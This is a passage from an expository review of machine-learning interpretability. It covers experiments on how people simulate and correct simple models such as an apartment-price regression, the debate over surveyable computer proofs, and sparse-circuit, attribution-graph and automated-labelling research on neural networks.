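However, the studies could easily have missed a cap. The rule experiments used only three lengths each, and a straight line fitted to three points would hide a sudden drop in performance between five lines and ten. The 2019 analysis left out more than half of the participants, and those it included had already shown that they could handle this kind of logic. Paid online workers are also poor stand-ins for doctors or auditors, who would know what the inputs meant and have more practice.

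The larger gap in the evidence is for large models. Apart from the deeper trees in the worksheet study, the largest models in these experiments had about ten rules, 11 leaves or 27 weights. If the time per line stayed constant, a reader could check a decision against about 170 rules in ten minutes at the 2018 rate, or 550 at the 2019 rate. But those rates come from people scanning ten lines or fewer on one screen, and a reader with several pages might lose their place, or give up and guess.

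## Predicting a model, spotting its mistakes and correcting it

In most experiments so far, researchers asked people to reproduce a model's answer and marked them right if they did. People who use a model at work also have to notice when its answer is wrong and do something about it. A display that helps people reproduce an answer can make it harder for them to spot and deal with a wrong one.

### Apartment prices with the weights shown or hidden

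Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, studied both tasks in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited on Mechanical Turk. Participants used a model's predictions to help them estimate the sale prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and distance from the subway.

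The researchers built two linear models, one using all eight facts and one using only the number of bathrooms and the floor area. They chose apartments for which both models gave the same prediction after rounding to the nearest $100,000, so only the presentation of the model differed. Some people saw the model's weights, and others saw only which facts it used and what it predicted. The smaller model was

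price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

For an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet, this gives $1,015,000.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom had no model. The rest practised on ten apartments, learning the actual price of each, and then saw twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and gave their own estimate of the selling price. The table shows averages from the 2021 version of the paper. The middle columns cover ten ordinary apartments, and the last covers an odd one with three bathrooms, for which the model predicted about $1.5 million.

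| What people saw | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Error in estimating the price | Estimate for the odd apartment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, weights shown | $132,000 | $233,000 | $1.48 million |
| Eight inputs, weights shown | $261,000 | $248,000 | $1.38 million |
| Two inputs, weights hidden | $206,000 | $232,000 | $1.36 million |
| Eight inputs, weights hidden | $239,000 | $234,000 | $1.25 million |

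People simulated the two-input model best when they could see its weights, with an average error of about 11% of the average price. The error doubled for people who saw eight weights, and they did worse than people who saw no weights and had only the practice examples.

Most people can't have been doing the calculation, even though the result is what a memory cap between two and eight would produce. Anyone who worked out the two-input formula would have been wrong by no more than the rounding, which is at most $50,000. At the speeds assumed earlier, that formula takes about 15 seconds and the eight-input formula about 50. Participants received a flat fee regardless of accuracy. One of the eight weights, on the total number of rooms, was also negative, which the researchers thought might have looked like a mistake.

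Simulating the model better did not make people use it better. On ordinary apartments, people who saw a model with two visible weights followed its predictions no more closely than those who saw a black box with eight inputs. All four groups with a model estimated prices better than people without one, whose average error was $331,000. But the two-input model's average error on these ten apartments was about $178,000, so people would have done better to copy its predictions.

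### A mistake that was harder to see with the weights in view

The researchers invented the odd apartment, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, to make the model fail. The model prices it at $1,516,000 but would price it at $816,000 with one bathroom, so it adds $700,000 for two extra bathrooms in a very small home. The apartment had no real selling price, but the researchers were confident that the model overpriced it.

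The researchers had expected people who could see the weights to be better at catching this, but those people stayed closer to the model's price (p = 0.003). The researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new people, dividing all the prices by ten in case New York prices had confused participants from elsewhere, and got the same result.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the weights caused information overload, in which a crowded display draws attention away from some of the items on it. They distinguish this from a load on working memory. Someone who can see a weight doesn't have to remember it, but the weight competes for attention with the facts about the apartment. A reader looking at "$350,000 per bathroom" may not notice that there is only one bedroom.

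They also considered anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to a number they have just seen. In the first two experiments, people gave their own estimate while their guess of the model's prediction was still on the screen. Those who knew the weights had correctly guessed that the prediction would be high. Those who didn't know them seem to have assumed that the model would adjust for the strange layout, so they guessed lower and had a lower number in front of them when they made their own estimate.

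In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all twelve prices before they learned anything about the model. They then saw its predictions and revised their estimates. This time, people who saw the weights corrected the model's mistake about as well as those who didn't.

The fourth experiment, with 800 people, used only the two-input model and removed that anchor by not asking participants to guess the model's prediction. Half of them saw a red message warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the weights priced the odd apartment at $1.43 million on average, and those who did not priced it at $1.32 million. With the message, both groups averaged $1.27 million. For an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, the message also lowered the estimates and left no significant difference between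 the groups.

The anchor can't be the whole explanation, because the weights did harm without it. But the evidence for overload is weaker than it looks. The message told people what was wrong, which would help them whatever the reason they had missed it, and the researchers did not record where anyone looked. If overload were the cause, eight weights should also distract people more than two, but in both of the first experiments people who saw eight weights moved further from the model's price for the odd apartment than people who saw two. In the fourth experiment, two weights and a constant, which is little information, were enough to cause the problem.

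The weights may instead have worked as a justification. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study of people using AI advice about cars, found that showing them how the system reached its advice did not help them judge whether it was correct, possibly because these details are not evidence about the car. Similarly, "$350,000 per bathroom" shows where the $1.5 million comes from but gives no reason to think that the apartment is worth it. A short justification may be easier to accept than a long one, which would fit the results for two weights and eight. None of the four experiments tested this directly.

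On either explanation, keeping a model small doesn't protect people from its mistakes. The two-input model is below every proposed size limit, yet people who saw its weights simulated it best and corrected it least. The researchers suggest asking people for their own estimate first, hiding the weights until someone asks for them, and training a second model to flag unusual cases. The third experiment gives some support for asking people for their own estimate first. The fourth shows that a flag can help, at least when the researchers already know which cases to flag.

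A pilot for the third experiment shows that memory can also interfere. People estimated each apartment's price before seeing the model's prediction for it, but they had already seen the model price earlier apartments. Those who had seen the two weights gave first estimates closer to the model's predictions than the other groups did, probably because they had the weights in mind. Their estimates were therefore no longer an independent check on the model.

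The participants were members of the public who used one kind of model for a short time. Experts who know what apartments cost, or who use the same model every day, might notice more.

### Predicting an algorithm from its behaviour

People can also predict a model without seeing any of its workings. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) showed each of 1,250 people a feed of political posts from Twitter/X, ranked by one of 25 algorithms. Participants had at least a minute to study posts from the top and bottom of the ranking, but weren't told what the algorithm was. After ten practice questions with feedback, they answered 30 more without it. For each question, they saw two new posts and predicted which one the algorithm would rank higher, so guessing would score 50%.

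The researchers argue that people can predict an algorithm only if it has all three of these properties:

- **Availability.** The idea behind the ranking comes easily to mind in that setting. People looking at a feed think of likes, but hardly anyone thinks of commas.
- **Compactness.** The behaviour forms a single concept for the reader, which is chunking in Miller's sense. Likes, views and replies can merge into "engagement", but likes and toxicity do not combine so easily.
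- **Alignment.** The person and the algorithm reach the same answer when they apply the concept. A classifier for caring posts that often makes mistakes is not aligned, even though everyone knows what caring means. (This is a different sense from the one in "AI alignment".)

Five of the algorithms had all three properties, and people predicted these correctly 85% of the time on average, compared with 54% for the other twenty. The two groups' accuracy ranges did not overlap, as these examples show.

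| How the algorithm ranked posts | Property it lacked | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Newest first | None | 79.6% or more |
| Writing quality, as judged by the language model GPT-4o | None | 79.6% or more |
| Number of first-person pronouns, such as "I" | Availability | 61.6% or less |
| Likes minus 20 times retweets, all divided by views | Compactness | 61.6% or less |
| Likes, with some posts swapped at random | Alignment | 61.6% or less |

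People therefore predicted a language model's judgement of writing quality far better than they predicted a simple word count. In the statistical analysis, only the combination of all three properties significantly raised accuracy. Participants who described the algorithm exactly right scored 97.5%, and those who got it completely wrong scored 55%, so the difficulty was mostly in working out the algorithm and much less in applying it.

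Some people scored well using the wrong rule. One scored 87% on the ranking by likes, retweets and views by always putting the post with fewer words first. Such a rule could fail on different posts.

The accuracies are probably higher than people would manage with an ordinary feed, because the two posts in each question came from the top and bottom eighths of the ranking, which made the difference easy to see. The researchers also decided for themselves which algorithms had which properties. The experiment was a revision of an earlier one, in which people predicted a ranking by likes per view better than the theory allowed. The researchers found that people had used other ideas that gave many of the same answers, and they left that algorithm out of the new version. The gap between 79.6% and 61.6% is still too large for these choices to explain easily.

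### Should concepts replace parameters as the measure of size?

The number of parameters explains almost nothing about these results. Popowski and colleagues say large language models have hundreds of billions of parameters, while the pronoun ranking needs only a list of words. Counting concepts seems to work better, because anyone who has been to school thinks of writing quality as one idea, however much computation a machine needs to judge it.

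But a count of concepts would not have predicted the results either. The share of commas in a post's punctuation is a single concept, yet people failed to predict the ranking based on it because the idea never occurred to them. Popowski and colleagues say that one variable is plainly compact and a hundred unrelated ones are not, but they find no obvious point in between where an algorithm becomes too complicated. What counts as one concept also depends on the reader, as it does for any chunk. They suggest the length of the shortest description of the algorithm's intended behaviour as a possible measure, but this depends on the reader too, because the description can be short only if the reader knows the words.

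The experiment also withheld the model itself, which is the most important aid for a reader with a printed model. Suppose one post has 900 likes, 20 retweets and 10,000 views, and another has 500 likes, 5 retweets and 4,000 views. With the formula in the table, the first scores (900 − 400)/10,000 = 0.05 and the second scores (500 − 100)/4,000 = 0.10. Anyone with the formula and a calculator can see that the second post ranks higher, although it has fewer likes. Likewise, someone who knows that the ranking depends on pronouns can count them. Writing the rule down makes an unavailable algorithm available and a non-compact one usable, but it would not help with GPT-4o, whose calculation nobody could carry out by hand.

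A familiar concept can also mislead people by hiding the cases where the model departs from it. The people in the apartment study who saw no weights were probably predicting the model's price by asking what an apartment was worth. That works reasonably well, but for a tiny apartment with three bathrooms they guessed too low, because the model's price did not match their idea of a sensible one. The concept made them worse at predicting the model's mistake but better at correcting it. Popowski and colleagues accept that their theory covers prediction, and that finding errors often requires understanding the model's internals.

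So the number of concepts is a useful second measure. It estimates how hard it is to learn what a model usually does, while the step count estimates how much work it takes to confirm what the model does in one case. A model can be small on either measure and large on the other.

### Matching the demand to the reader

A clinician who acts from memory has the strongest need for a model small enough to use in their head. At a bedside without a screen, a sensible model is a score with about five inputs and small whole-number points. The model could be larger if a phone did the adding.

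Such a score can still mislead a doctor when a patient doesn't fit it. The apartment results suggest that the doctor should examine the patient and form an opinion before adding up the points. Even professionals may not spot a model's mistakes when they are shown its reasoning. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study in which 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure. Biased AI advice that came with explanations reduced their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias.

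A defence lawyer checking a client's risk score has to work through one calculation. A general idea of how the score behaves is little use, because the client may be an exception. If the score were a weighted sum of 130 inputs, the calculation would take 13 minutes at the speeds assumed earlier, or a little over two hours at a tenth of that speed. A lawyer could do that in an afternoon, so the model can be far larger than the clinician's. The lawyer should also have a second, blank worksheet for arguing that a corrected record would have changed the score, because people did poorly on what-if questions when they could see only their finished working.

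A correct calculation can still start from a wrong record. Someone who works through the apartment formula perfectly gets $1,516,000, and nothing in the arithmetic shows that the result is absurd. The lawyer should therefore compare the inputs with the client's file before calculating. A lawyer who wants to argue that the score itself is unfair, perhaps because it counts arrests, only needs to understand what one or two of the weights measure.

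**An auditor with several weeks** can read the parts one at a time. At ten minutes each, they could read 720 parts in three 40-hour weeks, which would cover most additive models but only a sixth of the hospital readmission model. The auditor's advantage over an ordinary user is the question they ask. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the odd apartment by looking at the same weights they showed to participants. They noticed that the model added $350,000 for a bathroom whatever else was in the apartment, and asked which apartment would make that ridiculous. Participants wanted to know the price of the apartment in front of them, and the same number seems to have distracted or persuaded them.

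An auditor could also guess the model's output for many cases and investigate the surprises, as in the feed experiment. This works even for models that nobody can read, but it finds only the faults that show up in the chosen cases.

A developer correcting a fault needs to know what else the change will affect, which is harder than finding the fault. Suppose the developer of the apartment model reduces the weight on bathrooms from $350,000 to $100,000. The predicted price of the odd apartment drops to $766,000, which seems reasonable. But one of the real apartments in the study, with three bedrooms, two bathrooms and 1,530 square feet, sold for $2,530,000. The model had already priced it too low, at $1,970,000. The new weight would reduce that prediction to $1,470,000, more than a million dollars below the sale price.

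It is better to subtract $350,000 for each bathroom beyond the number of bedrooms. This doesn't change the prediction for the three-bedroom apartment, and it lowers the prediction for the odd one to $816,000. It also improves the prediction for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which sold for $649,000, from $1,190,000 to $840,000. But a studio has no bedroom and one bathroom, so its prediction would drop by $350,000 too. For one studio in the study, which sold for $775,000, the prediction would fall from $630,000 to $280,000. The developer has to make an exception for studios, retrain the model and test it again on all the apartments.

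If a model has only two weights, a developer can work out a correction on paper in a few minutes. Correcting a large neural network usually means retraining it, so understanding the training procedure matters more than understanding any single weight. In both cases the developer also needs test cases, because they could not have learned what studios sell for by reading the model.

### Where the four views would still disagree

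Setting a different requirement for each reader settles some of the argument about size, because people no longer have to agree on one limit. Those who think a model must fit in the head could still object that paper only delays the limit, because the auditor eventually has to tell someone what the model does, and the listener will remember only a few sentences. Those who favour stepping through the model would reply that a summary is useful only if someone can check it against the calculation.

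They would also disagree about the feed experiment. Supporters of the first view could cite it in their favor, since people did best when one idea was enough. Defenders of stepping through a model would say that the participants had learned to predict an algorithm without understanding it. Someone who wants each part to have a meaning would add that the participants could not have said which part to change if the ranking were unfair.

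The dispute about faults is mainly between people who want a model with readable parts and people who want a training procedure they understand. The first group thinks it is reckless to retrain a network that nobody can read, because the new version may have a different fault. The second group can answer that the bank that refits its credit model every month would need a new three-week audit each time.

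Experiments could settle part of this dispute. For example, researchers could give people the weights, a worksheet and plenty of time, ask them for their own estimate first, and see whether they then catch more mistakes than people with no weights. The third apartment experiment came closest to this test, and in it the weights neither helped nor hurt error correction. Other parts of the dispute depend on what people are owed. A defendant might be entitled to a calculation they can repeat or to a reason they can argue with, and a model can provide one without the other.

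## Whether understood parts add up to an understood whole

Understanding every part of an additive model is nearly enough to understand the whole, because the reader only has to add the parts together. In a large neural network, the parts affect one another through many layers, so a reader could know what each one does and still not know how the network will behave. People who want a model with readable parts usually assume that understanding every part is enough. Mathematicians and philosophers argued over the same question about long proofs decades before anyone tried to read a language model.

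### Proofs that nobody can survey

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions never match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken published a proof in 1977. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest of them. They drew up a list of arrangements of regions, at least one of which must appear in any such map, but showed that a map containing any of these arrangements cannot be the smallest. Alfred Kempe had tried the same strategy in 1879 with four cases, but his proof was wrong. Appel and Haken needed more than a thousand cases and used a computer for the calculations.

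Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, reconstruct the dispute that followed. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that a traditional proof is convincing, formalizable, and surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through it. The four-colour proof was not surveyable, because nobody could check the computer's part in a lifetime. Mathematicians believed the result because they trusted the computer, based on evidence about its hardware and software, much as they would trust a laboratory instrument. Tymoczko concluded that the theorem was the first in mathematics that people knew only from experience.

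Secco and Pereira object that Tymoczko used "survey" loosely, sometimes to mean seeing the whole proof at a glance and sometimes to mean checking it step by step. These two meanings are close to Lipton's two requirements for a model, that a person can hold it in mind and can step through it. Bassler's *The surveyability of mathematical proof* (2006) distinguishes local surveyability, being able to check every step, from global surveyability, understanding why the steps together prove the theorem. Lamberov's *Three Types of Surveyability of Mathematical Proof* (2024) adds a "mesoscopic" level at which a reader grasps steps in groups, similar to chunking.

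Paper can provide local surveyability without global surveyability. Tymoczko accepted that a full printout of the computer's work would be of little use to mathematicians. Hamami and Morris (2023) offer a possible explanation in *Understanding in Mathematics*. On their account, understanding a proof means reconstructing the plan behind it, and a reader can confirm that each line follows from earlier ones without seeing that plan.

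Tymoczko's critics mostly denied that any of this made the proof a new kind of proof. Paul Teller thought Tymoczko had confused a proof with checking it. To Teller, a good mathematician's proof that he could not follow would still be a proof in the ordinary sense, and he saw no reason to treat a computer's proof differently. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied that calculation has always depended partly on experience, whether a person or a machine does it. Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that people know the theorem only from experience, but thought a computer's report of a proof could be more trustworthy than a person's.

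Long hand proofs are not obviously safer than computer proofs. Viteri and DeDeo (2020), in *Epistemic Phase Transitions in Mathematical Proofs*, note that the risk of error grows rapidly as an argument gets longer. If each step has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of error, a proof of 10,000 steps has less than one chance in 20,000 of containing no mistake. Appel recalled an early talk at Berkeley on the proof of the four-color theorem, where people over forty could not believe a proof by computer and people under forty could not believe one with 700 pages of hand calculations. Software has since checked a complete formal version of the proof.

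The critics have a good case about proofs, but it doesn't carry over to neural networks. If every step of a proof is valid, the theorem is true, even if nobody has grasped the plan. But someone could know exactly what every neuron in a network responds to without knowing whether the network will give dangerous advice, because that depends on how the neurons combine. *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* (Sarkar, 2022) gives an example from physics. Newton's laws describe exactly how three bodies in space pull on one another, but no general formula gives their later positions, so physicists have to calculate the motion numerically for each case.

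### Circuits in sparse networks

Researchers who try to interpret neural networks look for circuits, small sets of connected units that carry out one function. Single neurons are poor starting points for this because many respond to several unrelated things. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over many of them.

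Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to limit how widely a network spreads a concept by training networks in which nearly all the weights are zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. They started with a dense network and, after every training step, kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They reduced the number of weights kept gradually, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest networks, about one weight in 1,000 remained.

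The networks learned to predict Python code. The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether to close a string of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, software searched for the smallest set of nodes (neurons and the channels that carry numbers between layers) that could do the task with every other node frozen at its average value. At the same task performance, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than circuits in dense networks that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance, so the rest of the network could not do the task alone.

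Gao and colleagues then worked out three circuits by hand.

| Task | Circuit | All connections of its main parts |
|---|---|---|
| Close a string with the matching quotation mark | 12 nodes, 9 connections | 41 |
| Close a list with one bracket or two | 7 nodes, 4 connections | 283, plus 1,217 for parts left out as redundant |
| Recall whether a variable holds a set or a string | 7 channels in two attention heads | 100 |

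In the circuit for quotation marks, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another has a positive activation for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark. An attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

The circuit for brackets gives better evidence of understanding, because it led to a prediction. One channel responds to each opening bracket, and an attention head averages that response over the preceding text. If the average is above a threshold, the network treats the list as nested and closes two brackets. Gao and colleagues predicted that this method would fail on long lists, since two opening brackets give an average of 0.1 in 20 tokens but only 0.01 in 200. The full network did fail on long nested lists, and so did dense networks of similar ability. Watching the network close short lists correctly would have given no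 reason to expect this.

Each circuit explains one task, but its parts also do other things. The four main parts of the quotation circuit have 41 connections, and the circuit uses nine of them. The other 32 matter for code outside the task. Only some of the nodes kept a single meaning throughout the training text. The researchers doubted that anyone could trace the bracket and variable circuits without knowing the tasks in advance.

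Each circuit took a researcher about a day, although the team had chosen the tasks because they looked simple. Sparse networks also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of the same ability. For a network of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. Gao and colleagues have not kept circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think sparse networks will probably never match the most capable models.

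Gao and colleagues have begun to train sparse networks alongside dense ones, with a translation between the two. Changing the type of quotation mark represented in the sparse network made the dense one much more likely to produce a single quotation mark. This method may eventually help people interpret ordinary models, but the results are preliminary. They also accept that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

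### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) left the original model unchanged and trained a more readable substitute. It replaces the model's neurons with a much larger number of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to a recognisable concept. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, the largest set contained 30 million features.

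For a smaller research model, the substitute chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. To study a single prompt, researchers add a correction for the remaining errors so that the outputs match exactly, then draw an attribution graph of which features influenced which others. The graph doesn't explain why the model's attention heads attended to the tokens they did. The original may also have reached its output by a different route, so researchers have to test the graph by changing features inside the original model.

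Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, graphed how a model's features interact when it completes the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

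Even for a short prompt, a full graph can have millions of connections. Removing the less important features typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth. That still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, which Ameisen and colleagues call "too much information to interpret all at once". Researchers therefore group related features into supernodes that readers can treat as chunks, such as one for everything to do with Texas.

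In one example, a graph for an acronym became less complete as it was simplified. With 236 nodes, it had a completeness score of 0.87, where 1 would mean that it accounted for all the influences on its important nodes. The score fell to 0.70 with 55 nodes and to 0.58 with 27, which is still several times more nodes than working memory can hold.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that a person needs a few hours to understand a circuit, even for prompts of only tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If a graph takes three hours and failures take as long as successes, each success takes about 12 hours. The published examples are successes, and even they cover only a small fraction of what the model does on those prompts.

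A graph also describes a single prompt. To learn how the parts interact in general, a reader could look at the weights between features, which are the same for every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the largest weights link features that are never active together, so these weights have no effect on real text. They needed statistics about the text, as well as the weights themselves, to identify which weights mattered.

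The approach worked better when restricted to sums of two numbers below 100. Most connections between the features active on these 10,000 sums made sense to a reader. For 36 + 59, one route computes the answer's last digit, 5, while another estimates its size, and together they give 95. Here the parts did add up to an understanding of the task, but the task is a tiny fraction of what a language model can do.

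If a large model has 30 million features, reading them all at one minute each would take 500,000 hours, or 250 years for someone who works 2,000 hours a year. A company could hire 250 people and finish in a year, but each of them would know less than half of one percent of the features. Nobody would know how a feature read by one person affects a feature read by another, and 30 million features can form about 450 trillion pairs.

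People may never read all the parts of a large collection, even if each part is readable. Sarkar gives the example of ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled photographs that thousands of researchers used to train image classifiers. It contained racist and misogynist labels for years before researchers went looking for them. One person would need over 40 years to check every label at 30 seconds each.

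### Descriptions written by machines

Software can now do much of the reading. In the usual method, a language model reads passages in which a feature is strongly active and writes a short description of what they have in common. A second language model reads only the description and predicts where the feature will be active in other passages. The closer its predictions are to the feature's real activity, the higher the description scores.

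In 2025 Ameisen and colleagues generally found human labels more reliable than automatic ones, and no automatic method grouped features well enough for their purposes. Both findings look dated now that Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, have automated the whole process, from finding the important neurons to grouping and describing them. They compared human and machine descriptions of eight groups of neurons that Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, uses for questions like the one about Dallas. The machine descriptions were as good as the human ones on which words activate a group, and better on the group's effect on the output. The comparison favours the machine a little, because the software writes several descriptions and keeps the one with the highest score.

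Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a simpler method. They gave a language model the descriptions of the features in a graph and asked it to sort them into named groups. Doing this by hand takes a researcher one or two hours per graph. The language model did it for a few cents on small graphs and about 60 cents on larger ones. They tested the groups by having another model read a group's description and try to pick out, from ten passages, the five that activate the group's features. It did about equally well with groups made by people and groups made by the language model.

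They also tested 100 questions that require an intermediate step, as the Dallas question requires Texas. The software found a group for that step in 97 of them. It missed the step in two others, and the graph for the last question did not contain it. Suppressing the group made the right answer less likely, which is good evidence that the original model used it. But on arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to capture the structure researchers already knew about.

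In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied single weights rather than features, and tried to describe when each one matters across all the text a model trained on. They set a weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote up to 100 short rules describing those places, such as "the word describes speech".

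To test a rule, the researchers kept the weight only where the rule applied. This had to undo at least 75% of the damage from removing it entirely. Keeping the weight only where the rule did not apply had to undo no more than 25%, and the rule could not cover more than half of the text. For the sparse code model from Gao and colleagues, 37% of the nonzero weights passed on the text that the language model had seen when writing the rules, but only 15% passed reliably on ten new samples of text.

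| What the machine described | Test | Machine | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words that activate a group of neurons (Arora and colleagues) | Correlation of predicted and real scores | 0.77 | 0.78 for people |
| A group's effect on the output (Arora and colleagues) | Correlation of predicted and real scores | 0.81 | 0.65 for people |
| Groups of features (Patel and colleagues) | Share of passages sorted correctly | about 82% | about 82% for people, 50% for guessing |
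| Single weights in two sparse models (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim) | Share with a rule that holds on new text | 15% and 9.6% | 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models |

The software has therefore caught up with people on some tests, partly because people did not do very well either. At 82% accuracy, someone reading a description gets nearly one passage in five wrong. In the best of the sparse models, 85% of the nonzero weights still have no reliable rule. Some of these weights hardly affect the output, but even among the weights with the largest effects, only about a quarter have a reliable rule.

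With these tools, the reader judges descriptions instead of writing them. At a minute each, a person could check 300 random descriptions in five hours. If all 300 were right, the overall error rate would probably be below 1%. But 1% of 30 million descriptions is 300,000, and a sample is unlikely to include the one feature that makes a model dangerous.

The reader also needs a way to judge that does not rely on the same kind of software. Appel said that anyone who doubted the four-colour proof could write their own short program to rerun the check, and he called the result an "easily replicable proof". A feature's score is just as easy to reproduce, but the judge is a language model that nobody has fully read either. Patel and colleagues got similar results with a different judge, which helps unless both judges make the same mistakes. Experiments on the original model, such as suppressing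 the Texas features, are more convincing because their outcomes do not depend on a judge.

An AI agent, a language model that carries out a series of steps with software tools, could go further by choosing which prompts to study and running these experiments itself. Patel and colleagues took a step toward this. Their software annotated 1,000 graphs for sentences from Wikipedia, and a language model rated how interesting each one was. The researchers looked at the top ten and found two worth reporting. In one, the model under study was completing a sentence about a highway that follows "the North", and features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water. The model then wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". Annotating 1,000 graphs by hand would have taken 1,000 to 2,000 hours. But nobody looked at the other 990 graphs, so a fault that the rating model rated uninteresting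 would have gone unnoticed.

### The race against complexity

Sarkar argued in 2022 that explanation was probably falling behind the growth in model size. Too much detail overwhelms people, so explanations of larger models must leave out more and differ more from the real calculation. Explanations also cost money, and he expected customers to prefer a cheaper or better model to an explainable one.

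The argument about size is convincing for an explanation of a whole model, but weaker for an explanation of one behaviour. The circuit that closes strings has nine connections, and it need not grow if the network also learns to write poetry. Gao and colleagues found that circuits became smaller when they made a network larger and kept the number of nonzero weights the same. An explanation can safely leave out most of a model if the omitted parts don't affect the behaviour being explained.

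Explaining a model's behavior has also quickly become easier. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for drawing attribution graphs of open models. Annotating a graph took hours of work, but within little more than a year Patel and colleagues had done it for less than a dollar. However, they worked with Gemma 2 2B, a small model from 2024. Cheaper labels also don't fix the errors and missing attention in the graphs, which are part of the reason only a quarter of prompts gave a satisfying insight.

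Researchers have made the fastest progress on questions about a particular output, such as why a model answered "Austin". But a safety researcher may need to know whether a model will ever behave dangerously, and then the features no one has read, the weights no rule describes and the 990 graphs no one has opened all matter. On that question Sarkar's pessimism still looks right, since the most capable models are far larger than any that researchers have taken apart.

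Sarkar thought losing the race would matter less than it seems. People accept short explanations from one another, such as "my bus was cancelled", without asking what anyone's neurons did, and most software does work in which mistakes do little harm. But he noted that one large model can serve both trivial and high-risk purposes, so its developer cannot know in advance which outputs someone will need to explain.
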